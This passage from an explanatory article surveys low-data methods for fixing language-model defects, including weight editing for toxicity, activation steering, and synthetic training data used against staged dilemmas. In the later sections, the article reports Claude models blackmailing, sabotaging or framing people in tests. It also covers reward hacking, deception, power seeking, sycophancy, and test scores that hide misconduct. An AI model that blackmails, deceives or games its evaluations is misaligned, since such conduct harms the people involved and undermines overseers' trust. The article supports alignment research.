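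4. An editing method changes the weights so that the model prefers the target to the main suppressed tokens.
5. The edited model writes the whole continuation again. FORGE keeps the edit if the toxicity of the full sentence has risen by no more than 0.02. Otherwise it restores the old weights, adds the offending token to the suppressed set and tries again.

FORGE then scans the rest of the sentence for more problems. It stops when no part exceeds the threshold or when it reaches a limit, such as 15 repairs or a maximum total change in the weights.

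The rest of FORGE depends on its third step, which uses the model's own ranking to choose a replacement for a toxic sentence. Earlier editing methods needed the right output in advance, such as the correct label for a film review or the new capital of a country, but a toxic sentence has no single right replacement.

### The margin constraint

The first of FORGE's two editing methods changes the output layer. This is a matrix with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the earlier layers produce a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Multiplying each number in a token's row by the matching number in $\mathbf{h}$ and adding the results gives that token's score, and the highest score wins. The edit must satisfy

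$$(\mathbf{w}'_j - \mathbf{w}'_t)\cdot\mathbf{h} \geq m \quad \text{for every suppressed token } t$$

Here $\mathbf{w}'_j$ is the edited row of the target token, $\mathbf{w}'_t$ is the edited row of a suppressed token, and $m$ is the required margin, which Hsu and colleagues set to 0.1.

The left-hand side is exactly linear in the weights because the edit doesn't change the earlier layers that produce $\mathbf{h}$, and no further function comes between the rows and the scores. Doubling a change to the rows therefore doubles its effect on the gap, and the solver can meet the constraint exactly. This requires the output matrix to be separate from the one that embeds input tokens. Many small models, including GPT-2, normally use one matrix for both, and editing it would also change $\mathbf{h}$.

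In an invented example, the hidden state has only two numbers, $\mathbf{h}$ = (2, 1). The row for "awful" is (1.0, 0.5) and the row for "kind" is (0.9, 0.2), so their scores are 2.5 and 2.0. "Kind" trails by 0.5 and must lead by 0.1, so the edit has to shift the gap by 0.6. The smallest change that does this adds (0.12, 0.06) to the row for "kind" and subtracts the same from the row for "awful". "Kind" then scores 2.30 and "awful" scores 2.20.

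The same edit affects every other sentence in which both words are candidates. Suppose "The storm last night was" gives the hidden state (2, 2). "Awful" originally scored 3.0 there and "kind" scored 2.2. That order should stay, but the edit cuts the lead of "awful" from 0.8 to 0.08. FORGE therefore adds a second constraint, that "awful" must still lead by at least 0.1 in the storm sentence. The smallest edit that satisfies both constraints shifts each row by (0.125, 0.05) instead. "Kind" now leads in the first sentence by 2.30 to 2.20, and "awful" leads in the storm sentence by 2.65 to 2.55.

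A real repair has several hundred constraints. They protect tokens already repaired in the same sentence, repairs made for earlier prompts, and the model's top predictions on 50 neutral prompts about topics such as weather and geography. Finding the smallest edit that meets them all is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers. FORGE also limits each edit to combinations of four dominant patterns in the output matrix. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a hidden state of 768 numbers, this reduces the unknowns from 38.6 million to 3,072.

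In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had first applied this kind of calculation to classifiers, which choose between a few labels. WARP edits the layer before the final one. Because a non-linear function follows the edited weights, the method has to approximate the edit's effect as linear, solve for the edit, and repeat. This took four to six rounds in their tests.

Even an exact margin does not guarantee a harmless sentence. It ensures that the target token scores higher than the listed suppressed tokens, but an unlisted token could score higher still, or the insult could reappear later in the sentence. FORGE therefore regenerates the sentence before accepting an edit.

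### Editing where ordinary text has no effect

The second editing method adapts *AlphaEdit* (2024), a technique for changing facts stored in a model. It edits layers in the middle of the network. To protect other behaviour, it restricts the weight changes to directions chosen to have little effect on that behaviour, instead of using a list of constraints.

Each of the edited matrices turns an input vector into an output vector. FORGE runs neutral text through the model, collects the input vectors, and looks for directions that rarely appear in them, called the null space. Suppose each input vector has three numbers and the third is always zero for ordinary text. A change that acts only on the third number then has no effect on ordinary text, but it can still affect a toxic sentence that produces the input (1, 2, 0.5). After each repair, FORGE also stores the input vector at the repaired position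 so that later edits tend not to act on it.

This method guarantees nothing about individual prompts, and it protects only the kinds of text represented in the neutral sample. For example, if that sample contained no poetry, an edit could make the model worse at poetry without breaking any of the method's rules.

### Results on five models

Hsu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 and on four newer models with up to 3 billion weights. They repaired about 40 prompts per model and evaluated on 1,886 others that mention gender and sex. Their bias score adds up the distances between each group's average toxicity and the average over all groups. LoRA changed only the output layer, while full fine-tuning changed all layers. Both used unlikelihood training on the same repair prompts. Each cell in the table gives the reduction in bias, followed by the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

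| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | FORGE, output layer | FORGE, null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76.8%, +26.5% | 92.3%, +407% | 72.3%, +7.4% | 94.1%, +3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.1%, +108% | 84.4%, +8,188% | 79.0%, +6.9% | 77.5%, +0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.8%, +20.6% | 87.8%, +3,110% | 87.9%, +6.3% | 77.8%, +0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7.3%, +69.4% | 94.3%, +7,438% | 80.0%, +20.4% | 99.5%, +20.0% |
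| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7%, +188% | 96.9%, +29,620% | 70.4%, +11.9% | 98.7%, +10.5% |

Full fine-tuning left the models unable to write coherent text. On Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose from about 14 to more than 4,000, so the low bias score was measured on gibberish. Both versions of FORGE cut bias by at least 70% on every model and raised perplexity by at most about 20%. Average toxicity also fell by 70% to 94%, so bias did not fall merely because the groups became equally toxic.

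LoRA's results were mixed. On GPT-2, it reduced bias more than the output-layer edit did, but it also raised perplexity more. On Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced average toxicity by 32.4%, but the reduction was uneven across groups and bias rose.

The null-space edit did better on the Llama models and GPT-2, while the output-layer edit did better on the Qwen models. To find out why, Hsu and colleagues switched off part of one layer at a time and measured how much toxicity fell. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer with the largest effect was about two-thirds of the way through the network, just within the range that the null-space method edits. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was close to the output. This suggests that the test could help choose where to edit with little computation, although Hsu and colleagues report the comparison for only two models.

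### Did the shortage of examples defeat fine-tuning?

The results show that FORGE can work with few prompts, but whether fine-tuning failed because it had few prompts is a separate question. The most direct evidence on that question is a test in which Hsu and colleagues reduced the training set in stages from 42 prompts to one. Bias after the output-layer edit fell in steps as prompts were added, and the null-space edit's results settled after one early deviation. LoRA's results jumped up and down all the way to 42 prompts.

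This test used only GPT-2, the oldest model in the study. Only nine of the 42 prompts needed repair there, so adding any of the other 33 gives FORGE nothing to edit and leaves its curve flat. Some of the stability would therefore appear even if each repair were mediocre. The gradient methods also used the same training recipe at every dataset size, and a learning rate that suits 40 examples may not suit five.

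The type of training may also have caused the failures. FORGE has a target token for every repair, which unlikelihood training lacks. It also gets far more information from each prompt, since the classifier judges up to 30 alternatives at every repaired position. Hsu and colleagues compared FORGE only with unlikelihood training and with a method that removes parts of the network. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on the sentences that FORGE produces, using SFT, or DPO with the original toxic sentences as the dispreferred responses. If that worked as well as FORGE, the benefit would come from finding good replacements rather than from editing locally.

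Results elsewhere make this explanation plausible. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on Solaiman and Dennison's 80 good answers barely changed its capability scores, and *Safety at One Shot* needed only one example, so some kinds of fine-tuning evidently work with a few dozen examples.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether full fine-tuning collapsed only because it ran too long. On GPT-2, they stopped training once perplexity on held-out text exceeded a set multiple of its original value. With a limit of 1.2 times, training ended after one pass through the data. Bias fell by 82.6% and perplexity rose by 22.9%, compared with 407% without the limit. Early stopping prevented most of the collapse and reduced bias more than the output-layer edit did, but it raised perplexity about three times as much. The null-space edit did better than early stopping on both measures. Hsu and colleagues did not repeat the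 test on the four newer models, where the collapse was far worse.

Another problem is that the toxicity classifier both guides every stage of the repair and supplies the final bias and toxicity scores. An edit that replaced an open insult with a sneer the classifier misses would therefore count as a success. Testing on 1,886 new prompts shows that the effect carries over to them, but it doesn't rule out this error. A second classifier or human readers could catch it.

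FORGE's guarantees cover only the prompts it repaired. Even for those prompts, the rule for accepting an edit compares each version of a sentence only with the previous one, so toxicity could rise by 0.3 over 15 edits with a tolerance of 0.02 each. This seems unlikely to matter much in practice, since on GPT-2 FORGE accepted 16 of 17 edits and all nine repairs ended below the threshold.

WARP corrected all of its 47 to 108 repair examples and kept every protected prediction. It also did better than fine-tuning on new texts that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. But on ordinary held-out examples that the classifier had previously got right, accuracy fell to between 83.8% and 92.7%, a bigger loss than full fine-tuning caused in three of four cases. When Hsu and colleagues removed the protected examples altogether, accuracy dropped almost to zero, which suggests that choosing what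 to protect is as important to an exact edit as choosing what to repair.

### Finding the part of the network that makes an error

FORGE looks for the token responsible for a fault, while *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the responsible weights. *RESCUE* applies this idea to errors in maths and medicine. These are failures of capability more than of conduct, but the work tests whether a hundred examples are enough to locate a fault.

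The RESCUE experiments began with a question that a model got wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote a hundred variants with the same logic but different names and numbers. One pattern involved averaging scores after dropping the lowest. Gemini also corrected the model's wrong answers, changing as little as possible. The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, contain many matrices, and each row of a matrix produces one number. RESCUE looks for a small set of rows that can be switched off to correct the wrong answers without changing the right ones.

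RESCUE selects the rows to train in three stages, all with the weights frozen. First, it learns which rows to switch off by making Gemini's corrected answers more likely. Next, the model with those rows off writes four answers to each question, and RESCUE adjusts the selection to favour the better-scoring ones, because a model writing freely can make mistakes at points the corrected answers don't cover. Finally, it switches groups of rows back on where this does no harm. Liu and colleagues call the rows that remain off an error circuit, and only these rows then receive further training.

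Switching off less than 1% of the rows raised accuracy on each pattern from 0–36% to 76–95%. As a control, Liu and colleagues started the search from random selections of the same size, for two patterns per model. Average accuracy then stayed at or below 13.5%, so the location of the rows mattered.

However, these accuracies include the questions used to find the rows, which make up about four-fifths of each set. A harder test reworded the same problems and turned the original rows off. Llama gained 46 percentage points on average, but Qwen gained only 15 and ended between 16% and 42%. Much of what RESCUE found in Qwen was apparently specific to the original wording. On medical questions, accuracy on the repair set rose by 75 points for Qwen and 81 for Llama, but on the wider collection of exam questions it rose by one point for Qwen and not at all for Llama.

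The comparison with LoRA again depends on the model. After training on a mixed set of maths errors, Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 80% to 91% with RESCUE and to 88% with LoRA. The two methods preserved its other abilities about equally well. Llama's score rose from 73% to 77% with RESCUE but fell to 50% with LoRA. Scarce data alone is unlikely to explain that drop, because Qwen improved with LoRA.

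RESCUE also repaired a series of faults one after another, as a maintainer would have to. After five repairs, no earlier repair had lost more than eight points. Llama's score on a harder maths test fell from 48% to 42% over the series, so side effects can accumulate even when the repairs last.

### Steering features while the model writes

A third approach, called activation steering, changes the model's internal state each time it generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. It is easy to undo, but whoever runs the model must apply it to every response.

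*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed et al., 2026) steers the model using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a polite opening phrase. DSPA uses one autoencoder at an early layer to describe the prompt and another at a later layer to adjust the response.

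From a set of preference pairs, DSPA computes an association between every prompt feature $i$ and every response feature $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\left[\rho_j(x_k, y_k^{+}) - \rho_j(x_k, y_k^{-})\right]$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and $x_k$, $y_k^{+}$ and $y_k^{-}$ are the prompt, the preferred response and the dispreferred response of pair $k$. $g_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is unusually active in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_j$ is the share of response tokens on which feature $j$ is active. Suppose prompt feature $i$ is unusually active in two of four pairs. If response feature $j$ is active on 10% of the preferred tokens and 30% of the dispreferred ones in the first of these two pairs, and on 20% and 30% in the second, then $A_{ij}$ = (−0.2 − 0.1) / 4 = −0.075. A negative value means that, for prompts with feature $i$, feature $j$ tends to be more active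 in the dispreferred responses than in the preferred ones.

When a new prompt arrives, DSPA takes its 32 most active features and adds up their associations with each response feature. It then weakens the 16 response features with the lowest totals, but only on tokens where they are already active. Once the autoencoders exist, the method needs no gradient training, only averages, and the averages for common features stabilise after few examples.

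The table below gives MT-Bench scores with 250 preference pairs, except in the last two columns, which use the full set of about 61,000 pairs. GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Model | Before | DSPA, 250 pairs | DPO, 250 pairs | DSPA, all pairs | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 3.95 | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 | 4.82 | 4.10 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 | 4.69 | 4.34 | 4.86 | 5.52 |

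The comparison between DSPA and DPO supports the argument about scarce data better than the GPT-2 test does. With 250 pairs, DPO gained less than DSPA on all three models and made Gemma-2-9B worse. With all the data, DPO caught up with DSPA on the Gemma models and did much better on Qwen. Wedgwood and colleagues note that they tuned DPO only lightly, so it may perform better with more tuning.

The gain for the smallest model at 250 pairs is negligible. On AlpacaEval, another automatically graded test, the model's score fell from 17.54 to 16.81 with DSPA. With 100 pairs, a setting tested only on this model, its MT-Bench score held steady with DSPA but fell sharply with a heavier fine-tuning method.

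The count of 250 also leaves out the separate preference dataset that Wedgwood and colleagues had used to fine-tune their autoencoders. In a comparison on Gemma-2-9B with a different judge, the fine-tuned autoencoders scored 3.48, while publicly available ones scored 3.04. Anyone whose model has no good autoencoders would have to train them before using DSPA.

DSPA records which features it changes, so one can examine what it learned from the preference data. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, categorized the 50 features that DSPA would weaken most in Gemma-2-9B. It put 34 in a category for managing the conversation, which includes filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 features chosen at random. Only five of the features DSPA would weaken concerned subject matter. No human systematically checked the labels, but they suggest that a correction drawn from general preference data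 would mostly change tone. In a flattering model, such a correction might remove phrases like "What a great question" without removing the false agreement that follows.

Models also sometimes recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while they answered questions. In 3.8% of responses, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, although the steering was still on. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues note that this could also interfere with useful steering. However, their steering was strong enough to derail most answers, and a mild correction towards sensible text may not cause errors for the model to recover from.

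### Which defects have a place to edit

A FORGE-style edit needs an automatic detector for the defect, a short span of text that contains it, and a harmless alternative that fits in the same place. Slurs and insults usually meet all three conditions. So would a product name that the model must not mention, which a simple text search could detect. Maintainers with access to the weights and forty prompts that trigger such a defect have good reason to try a local edit first, especially on a small model like those in the FORGE study.

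Flattery usually fails the second condition. Suppose a student submits a weak essay and the model calls it "a brilliant, moving and flawless piece of work". Deleting any one of those adjectives leaves the other two, so the verdict doesn't change much and FORGE's second step finds nothing. If the model praises the prose without mentioning that the argument is circular, the fault is an omission, so there is no token to replace. The same problem arises when a model plans blackmail over several steps, each of which may look innocent.

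Agreement with a false claim is an intermediate case, because it may depend on whether the answer opens with "Yes" or "No". An edit to the output layer could raise "No" above "Yes" when a user says that water boils at a higher temperature up a mountain. But the edit's effect depends only on the hidden state, so if true and false claims produce nearly the same hidden state at that point, the model will start rejecting true claims as well. The true version of each claim could be added as a protected example, just as the storm sentence protected "awful" above. If the model represents the two versions differently, an edit that satisfies both constraints may exist. If it doesn't, the solver will either find no such edit or find one so large that it changes many other outputs. The FORGE experiments don't test this, since they cover only toxicity and gender bias.

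## The case for letting models expand a few human judgements into training data

Flattery and blackmail rarely depend on a single word that an editing method could replace, and correcting them by example takes more writing than most projects can manage. Advocates of synthetic data propose that a model do most of that writing. A person can state in a few seconds that an assistant must never use private information to pressure anyone, but would need months to turn that rule into thousands of varied situations, each with a response worth imitating. A capable language model can draft them with little supervision. If human judgement is scarce, it makes sense to use it to write a principle or choose one instructive failure, and let a model do the rest.

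The plan only works if the model applies a principle better when the principle is in its prompt than when it isn't. Otherwise, a model prone to blackmail would write training data that excuses blackmail. Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt gives some reason for optimism, since it drew much better answers from pretrained models than a bare question did. Context distillation can then make the better answers the default. Developers generate responses with a helpful instruction in the prompt, delete the instruction, and fine-tune the model to give the same responses without it.

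Anthropic researchers introduced an early system of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, then supplies preference data by comparing pairs of answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used this framework to train the pretrained Mistral-7B on two sets of principles, with DPO in place of the original reinforcement learning, which shows that the procedure can run on a small open model. However, the study compared the two models by reading their answers to 100 provocative prompts. This method is better for seeing how the models differ than for measuring how well either behaves.

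### Practising on temptations

The fullest evidence comes from the staged dilemmas in which Claude models blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three such tests, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 initially had an average misconduct rate of 22%.

The researchers first tried fine-tuning on examples of good conduct, using about 10,000 transcripts written by Claude in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats competes with a rival system for all the repair work in its region, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. A language model judge kept only the transcripts in which the AI resisted. Fine-tuning on these 30 million tokens reduced the rate only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right conduct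 in a situation much like the test.

The researchers then tried context distillation. They added a paragraph to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) while Claude wrote its responses, then removed the paragraph before training. The best of several versions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving final decisions to humans. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data, to 85 million tokens, cut it to about 1%.

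The AI behaves properly in both versions of the data, but with the added paragraph it spends more of its response on the ethics. For instance, when it has a chance to alter performance data, it calls this falsifying records and plans to challenge the decision through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from examples of good reasoning than from examples of good conduct alone. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because a partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set gave similar results. But the added paragraph may also have changed what the AI did, perhaps by making it raise objections more often. Training on the same transcripts with the reasoning cut out would separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report such a test.

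### Advising on someone else's dilemma

In the difficult advice set, the AI has nothing to gain. In one transcript, which the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid works under company rules that require human approval before any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25% for automated responses. Claude declines to name a number because the decision should involve operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators. It asks why an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. It then suggests letting software take easily reversed measures immediately and keeping human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage.

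Claude Sonnet 4 produced this set, and was also the model that the researchers trained on it. They chose it as the writer because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document describing the character and conduct the company wants, into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
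3. Have Claude draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review and improve the draft, using written guidance. The guidance complains, for example, that simulated users introduce themselves by name and write long, tidy messages, which real users seldom do.
5. Generate a response while a temporary instruction in the system prompt encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole transcript beside the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

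Kutasov and colleagues then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | — | 22% |
| Temptations, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Temptations, responses written with the added paragraph | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million | about 1% |
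| Difficult advice without step 4 | — | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | — | 19% |

The introduction to their post gives the rate after difficult advice as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%. Leaving out the prompt review made no clear difference, since 2% is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, the advice set barely worked, even with the temporary instruction in step 5 still in place. Sonnet 4 wrote much better lessons when it edited a finished answer against the text of a principle than when it answered under a general instruction to follow one, which supports the assumption behind the approach.

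The same result complicates the comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens. The researchers describe no such rewrite for the temptation sets, so the two kinds of data differ in how they were edited as well as in the situations they cover. Rewritten temptation responses might also have worked with far fewer tokens. The advice set was also closer to the test than its subject matter suggests. According to a fuller description of the pipeline, it began with a summary of the worrying behaviour, a willingness to take extreme action to advance one's own interests, and a request for principles that seemed relevant to it. The power-grid answer teaches deference to human decisions on serious matters, which the blackmailing model lacked.

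### How a good score can hide the fault

The choice between the temptation set and the advice set can matter even if both reach 1%, because a test of conduct covers only a few situations and developers run it to learn about all the others. Suppose a model misbehaves in twenty kinds of situation and the test covers three of them. Training on close variants of those three can bring the score to zero while the model still misbehaves in the other seventeen. The developers are then worse off in one respect, because they can no longer tell from the test that the model misbehaves.

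Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on the temptation scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so the experimental models make a better comparison. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct, the model trained on difficult advice did better overall than the models trained on either temptation set. The temptation sets lowered the score on the dilemmas but did not reduce misconduct on the wider assessment.

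Publication can spoil a test in the same way. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models from three companies on two published scenarios, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage. No model took the harmful action, though some responses ended before the model stated its choice. The paper suggests that training at these companies now covers the published scenarios, and recommends harder, less public ones. The trials were few, and the models may instead behave better than their predecessors in general, which a widely known test can't distinguish from training on the scenarios.

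### A3: starting from one bad answer

A constitution contains a lot of human judgement, but the automated agent described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) starts with only one query and one example of the bad behaviour that query produced. A tester or an auditing tool might supply both. The agent then has to work out how far the problem extends, just as the maintainers with forty prompts do.

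The agent first forms a hypothesis about why the query made the model fail. If the model abandoned a correct answer about the boiling point of water when the user objected, the hypothesis might be that it gives in whenever a user rejects a fact. Each new hypothesis changes at most two things about an earlier one, such as the topic or the form of the objection. For every hypothesis, the agent generates 20 queries that should provoke the failure and 20 harmless counterparts, such as ones where the user corrects a real mistake. It then measures how often the model fails on each kind and uses the results to choose further hypotheses. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce 2,000 to 2,400 queries.

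The agent sets aside the hypotheses that differ most from the rest as an out-of-distribution test. It fine-tunes the model with SFT and LoRA, mixing the new examples with ordinary post-training data so that the model keeps its other abilities. Over 30 attempts, it adjusts the mixture, the learning rate and other settings. Zhang and colleagues asked for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most one percentage point on capability tests, and as few false alarms on harmless queries as possible.

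A3 was tested on Qwen-2.5-7B for sycophancy, political bias, and jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one query. In one comparison on sycophancy, the corrected model failed on 5.3% of the queries in the out-of-distribution test, just missing the target, and had a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Putting 20 selected examples in the prompt instead left a failure rate of 35%. For jailbreaks, a simpler pipeline generated ten times as many prompts as it needed and kept the tenth that provoked the worst answers. Its failure rate on the out-of-distribution test was 12.7%, so A3's repeated adjustments probably helped.

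On a sycophancy test built by other researchers, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But 42% is still far above the 5.3% on A3's own test. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, yet the gap suggests that A3's hypotheses missed much of what the outside test counts as sycophancy. An agent that generates both the training data and the test can easily leave the same things out of both.

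How well the correction worked also depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost its other abilities so readily that the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training mixture, and the failure rate on sycophancy fell by little more than two points. When Zhang and colleagues reused the fixed settings that had suited Qwen, Llama's score on the knowledge test dropped from 46% to 12%.

"One example" also understates the human contribution. Somebody had to decide that a neutral model presents opposing views on political questions but doesn't hedge on factual ones. The researchers wrote the expected behaviour into the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every answer. These instructions serve the same purpose as the written rule in the hand-built set against false agreement, and would cause the same problems if they were vague.

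### Automated researchers

A3 chooses the examples and settings but keeps to one training method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went further in August 2026 and left the choice of method to the model too. Their automated researchers are agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Four other agents first survey the literature on a given failure. Five researchers then work on it in parallel, each repeating the same loop:

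1. Read the survey and the scores of earlier attempts, search the web, and choose a training method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that the explanation can't change to suit them.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which checks it against the rules.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, then post the score and code for the other researchers to use.

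The loop runs for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. The rules forbid training on test data, or on text written by the automated researcher or any stronger model. The automated researcher therefore contributes the plan and the code, but not the training answers. About three-quarters of the methods used answers written by the target model, and nearly all used templates.

The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers. For each benchmark $b$, it is

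$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

where $\text{baseline}_b$ is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The researchers combine three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives about 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the whole score is zero. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

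The table lists the ten failures and the best result for each. The fourth column gives the median number of training examples across all the methods tried, and the last gives the size of the larger model on which Chen and colleagues repeated a leading method.

| Failure | Target model | Gap closed | Typical examples | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 1,000 | 2× |
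| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 430–470 | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 1,490 | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 900 | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 300 | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 350 | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 430–470 | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2,800 | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2,010 | 2× |
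| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 430–470 | 2× |

The write-up gives the size of the larger model as both 4.5 and 4.7 times the original, and both figures are correct. The 4.5 figure is for deception, where the researchers moved from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B. The 4.7 figure is the largest of the ten ratios and is for power seeking, where they moved from a Llama model with 3 billion weights to a Phi model with 14 billion. They reran the training program on each larger model, so the results show that the training method transfers to larger models, sometimes even in another model family.

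Models trained with the top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw. Some of these hidden benchmarks differed more than others from the tests the researchers had used. The one for prompt injection required the model to use software tools, while the one for power seeking used different games from the same collection. The trained models also did better than the untrained model in nearly all conversations with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge.

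The search needed several benchmarks to produce these results. When Chen and colleagues scored the methods for prompt injection on a single benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three larger trials on jailbreaks had similar results. This is the same problem as with the temptation set, and an automated search makes it easier to run into.

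### What the search found

The winning method for reducing deception resembles the hand-built set against false agreement. The target model could state certain facts correctly but would contradict them under pressure or when a passage already contained an error. The automated researcher built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, such as the wrong capital for a country. The training answers continued from the true statement and corrected the false one. As with the two versions of the pasta claim, always disagreeing would match only one answer in each pair. The full set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and every factual answer in it came from the target model.

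Data helped less with sycophancy than the case for synthetic data might suggest. Chen and colleagues repeated the search using only plain SFT, but let the researchers build any data the rules allowed. The best result closed 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted search. Adding a second training objective, which trains the model to match the probabilities another copy assigns to every possible next token, raised the result to 18.7%. In the unrestricted winner, activation steering first pushed that copy away from sycophancy. Each version of the search ran only once and on one small model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, more synthetic examples may do little for a fault that is hard to correct if the training method is poorly suited to using them.

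Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could correct a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison is imperfect because the search optimised for the same kind of audit that supplied the final score, while production training must address far more than ten failures. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

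### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods under the same rules. Each had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

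The contest was uneven. The people submitted a written proposal, which the researchers implemented, and never saw a score. The automated researchers had about 150 attempts at each failure and could learn from every one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the result somewhat. They don't treat the exercise as a direct comparison, and suggest that machines could find promising methods for people to refine.

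The averages reported for deception are also hard to compare. According to Anthropic, automated research closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the final results of several searches, while the second averages all six human ideas, good and bad. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly 70% of the gap without any trial runs. Both used the same core idea, training the model on its own honest answers. A person with the same processor and two days to experiment might well have caught up.

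Chen and colleagues also gave 30 searches a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 searches without one. All the searches could read the same literature, so this result is only weak evidence about the value of human research in general. It does suggest that expert time is better spent deciding what to measure than proposing the first method.

### Who pays for the search

A method that needs little human input can still need a lot of computation. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026) describe training on written principles as computationally demanding and in need of careful engineering. They have an interest in the contrast because they propose a method that needs no training, but the pipelines above support their claim to some extent. Every example in the difficult advice set required several calls to a large model, and Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of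 their datasets before settling on one.

Each automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in fees for the underlying model, so running five for the full 48 hours costs about $960. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people, a single eight-hour proposal costs more, at $1,200. The $960 doesn't include processors. About 150 half-hour training runs add 75 processor-hours, plus the time needed for scoring, but a small company could still afford the search.

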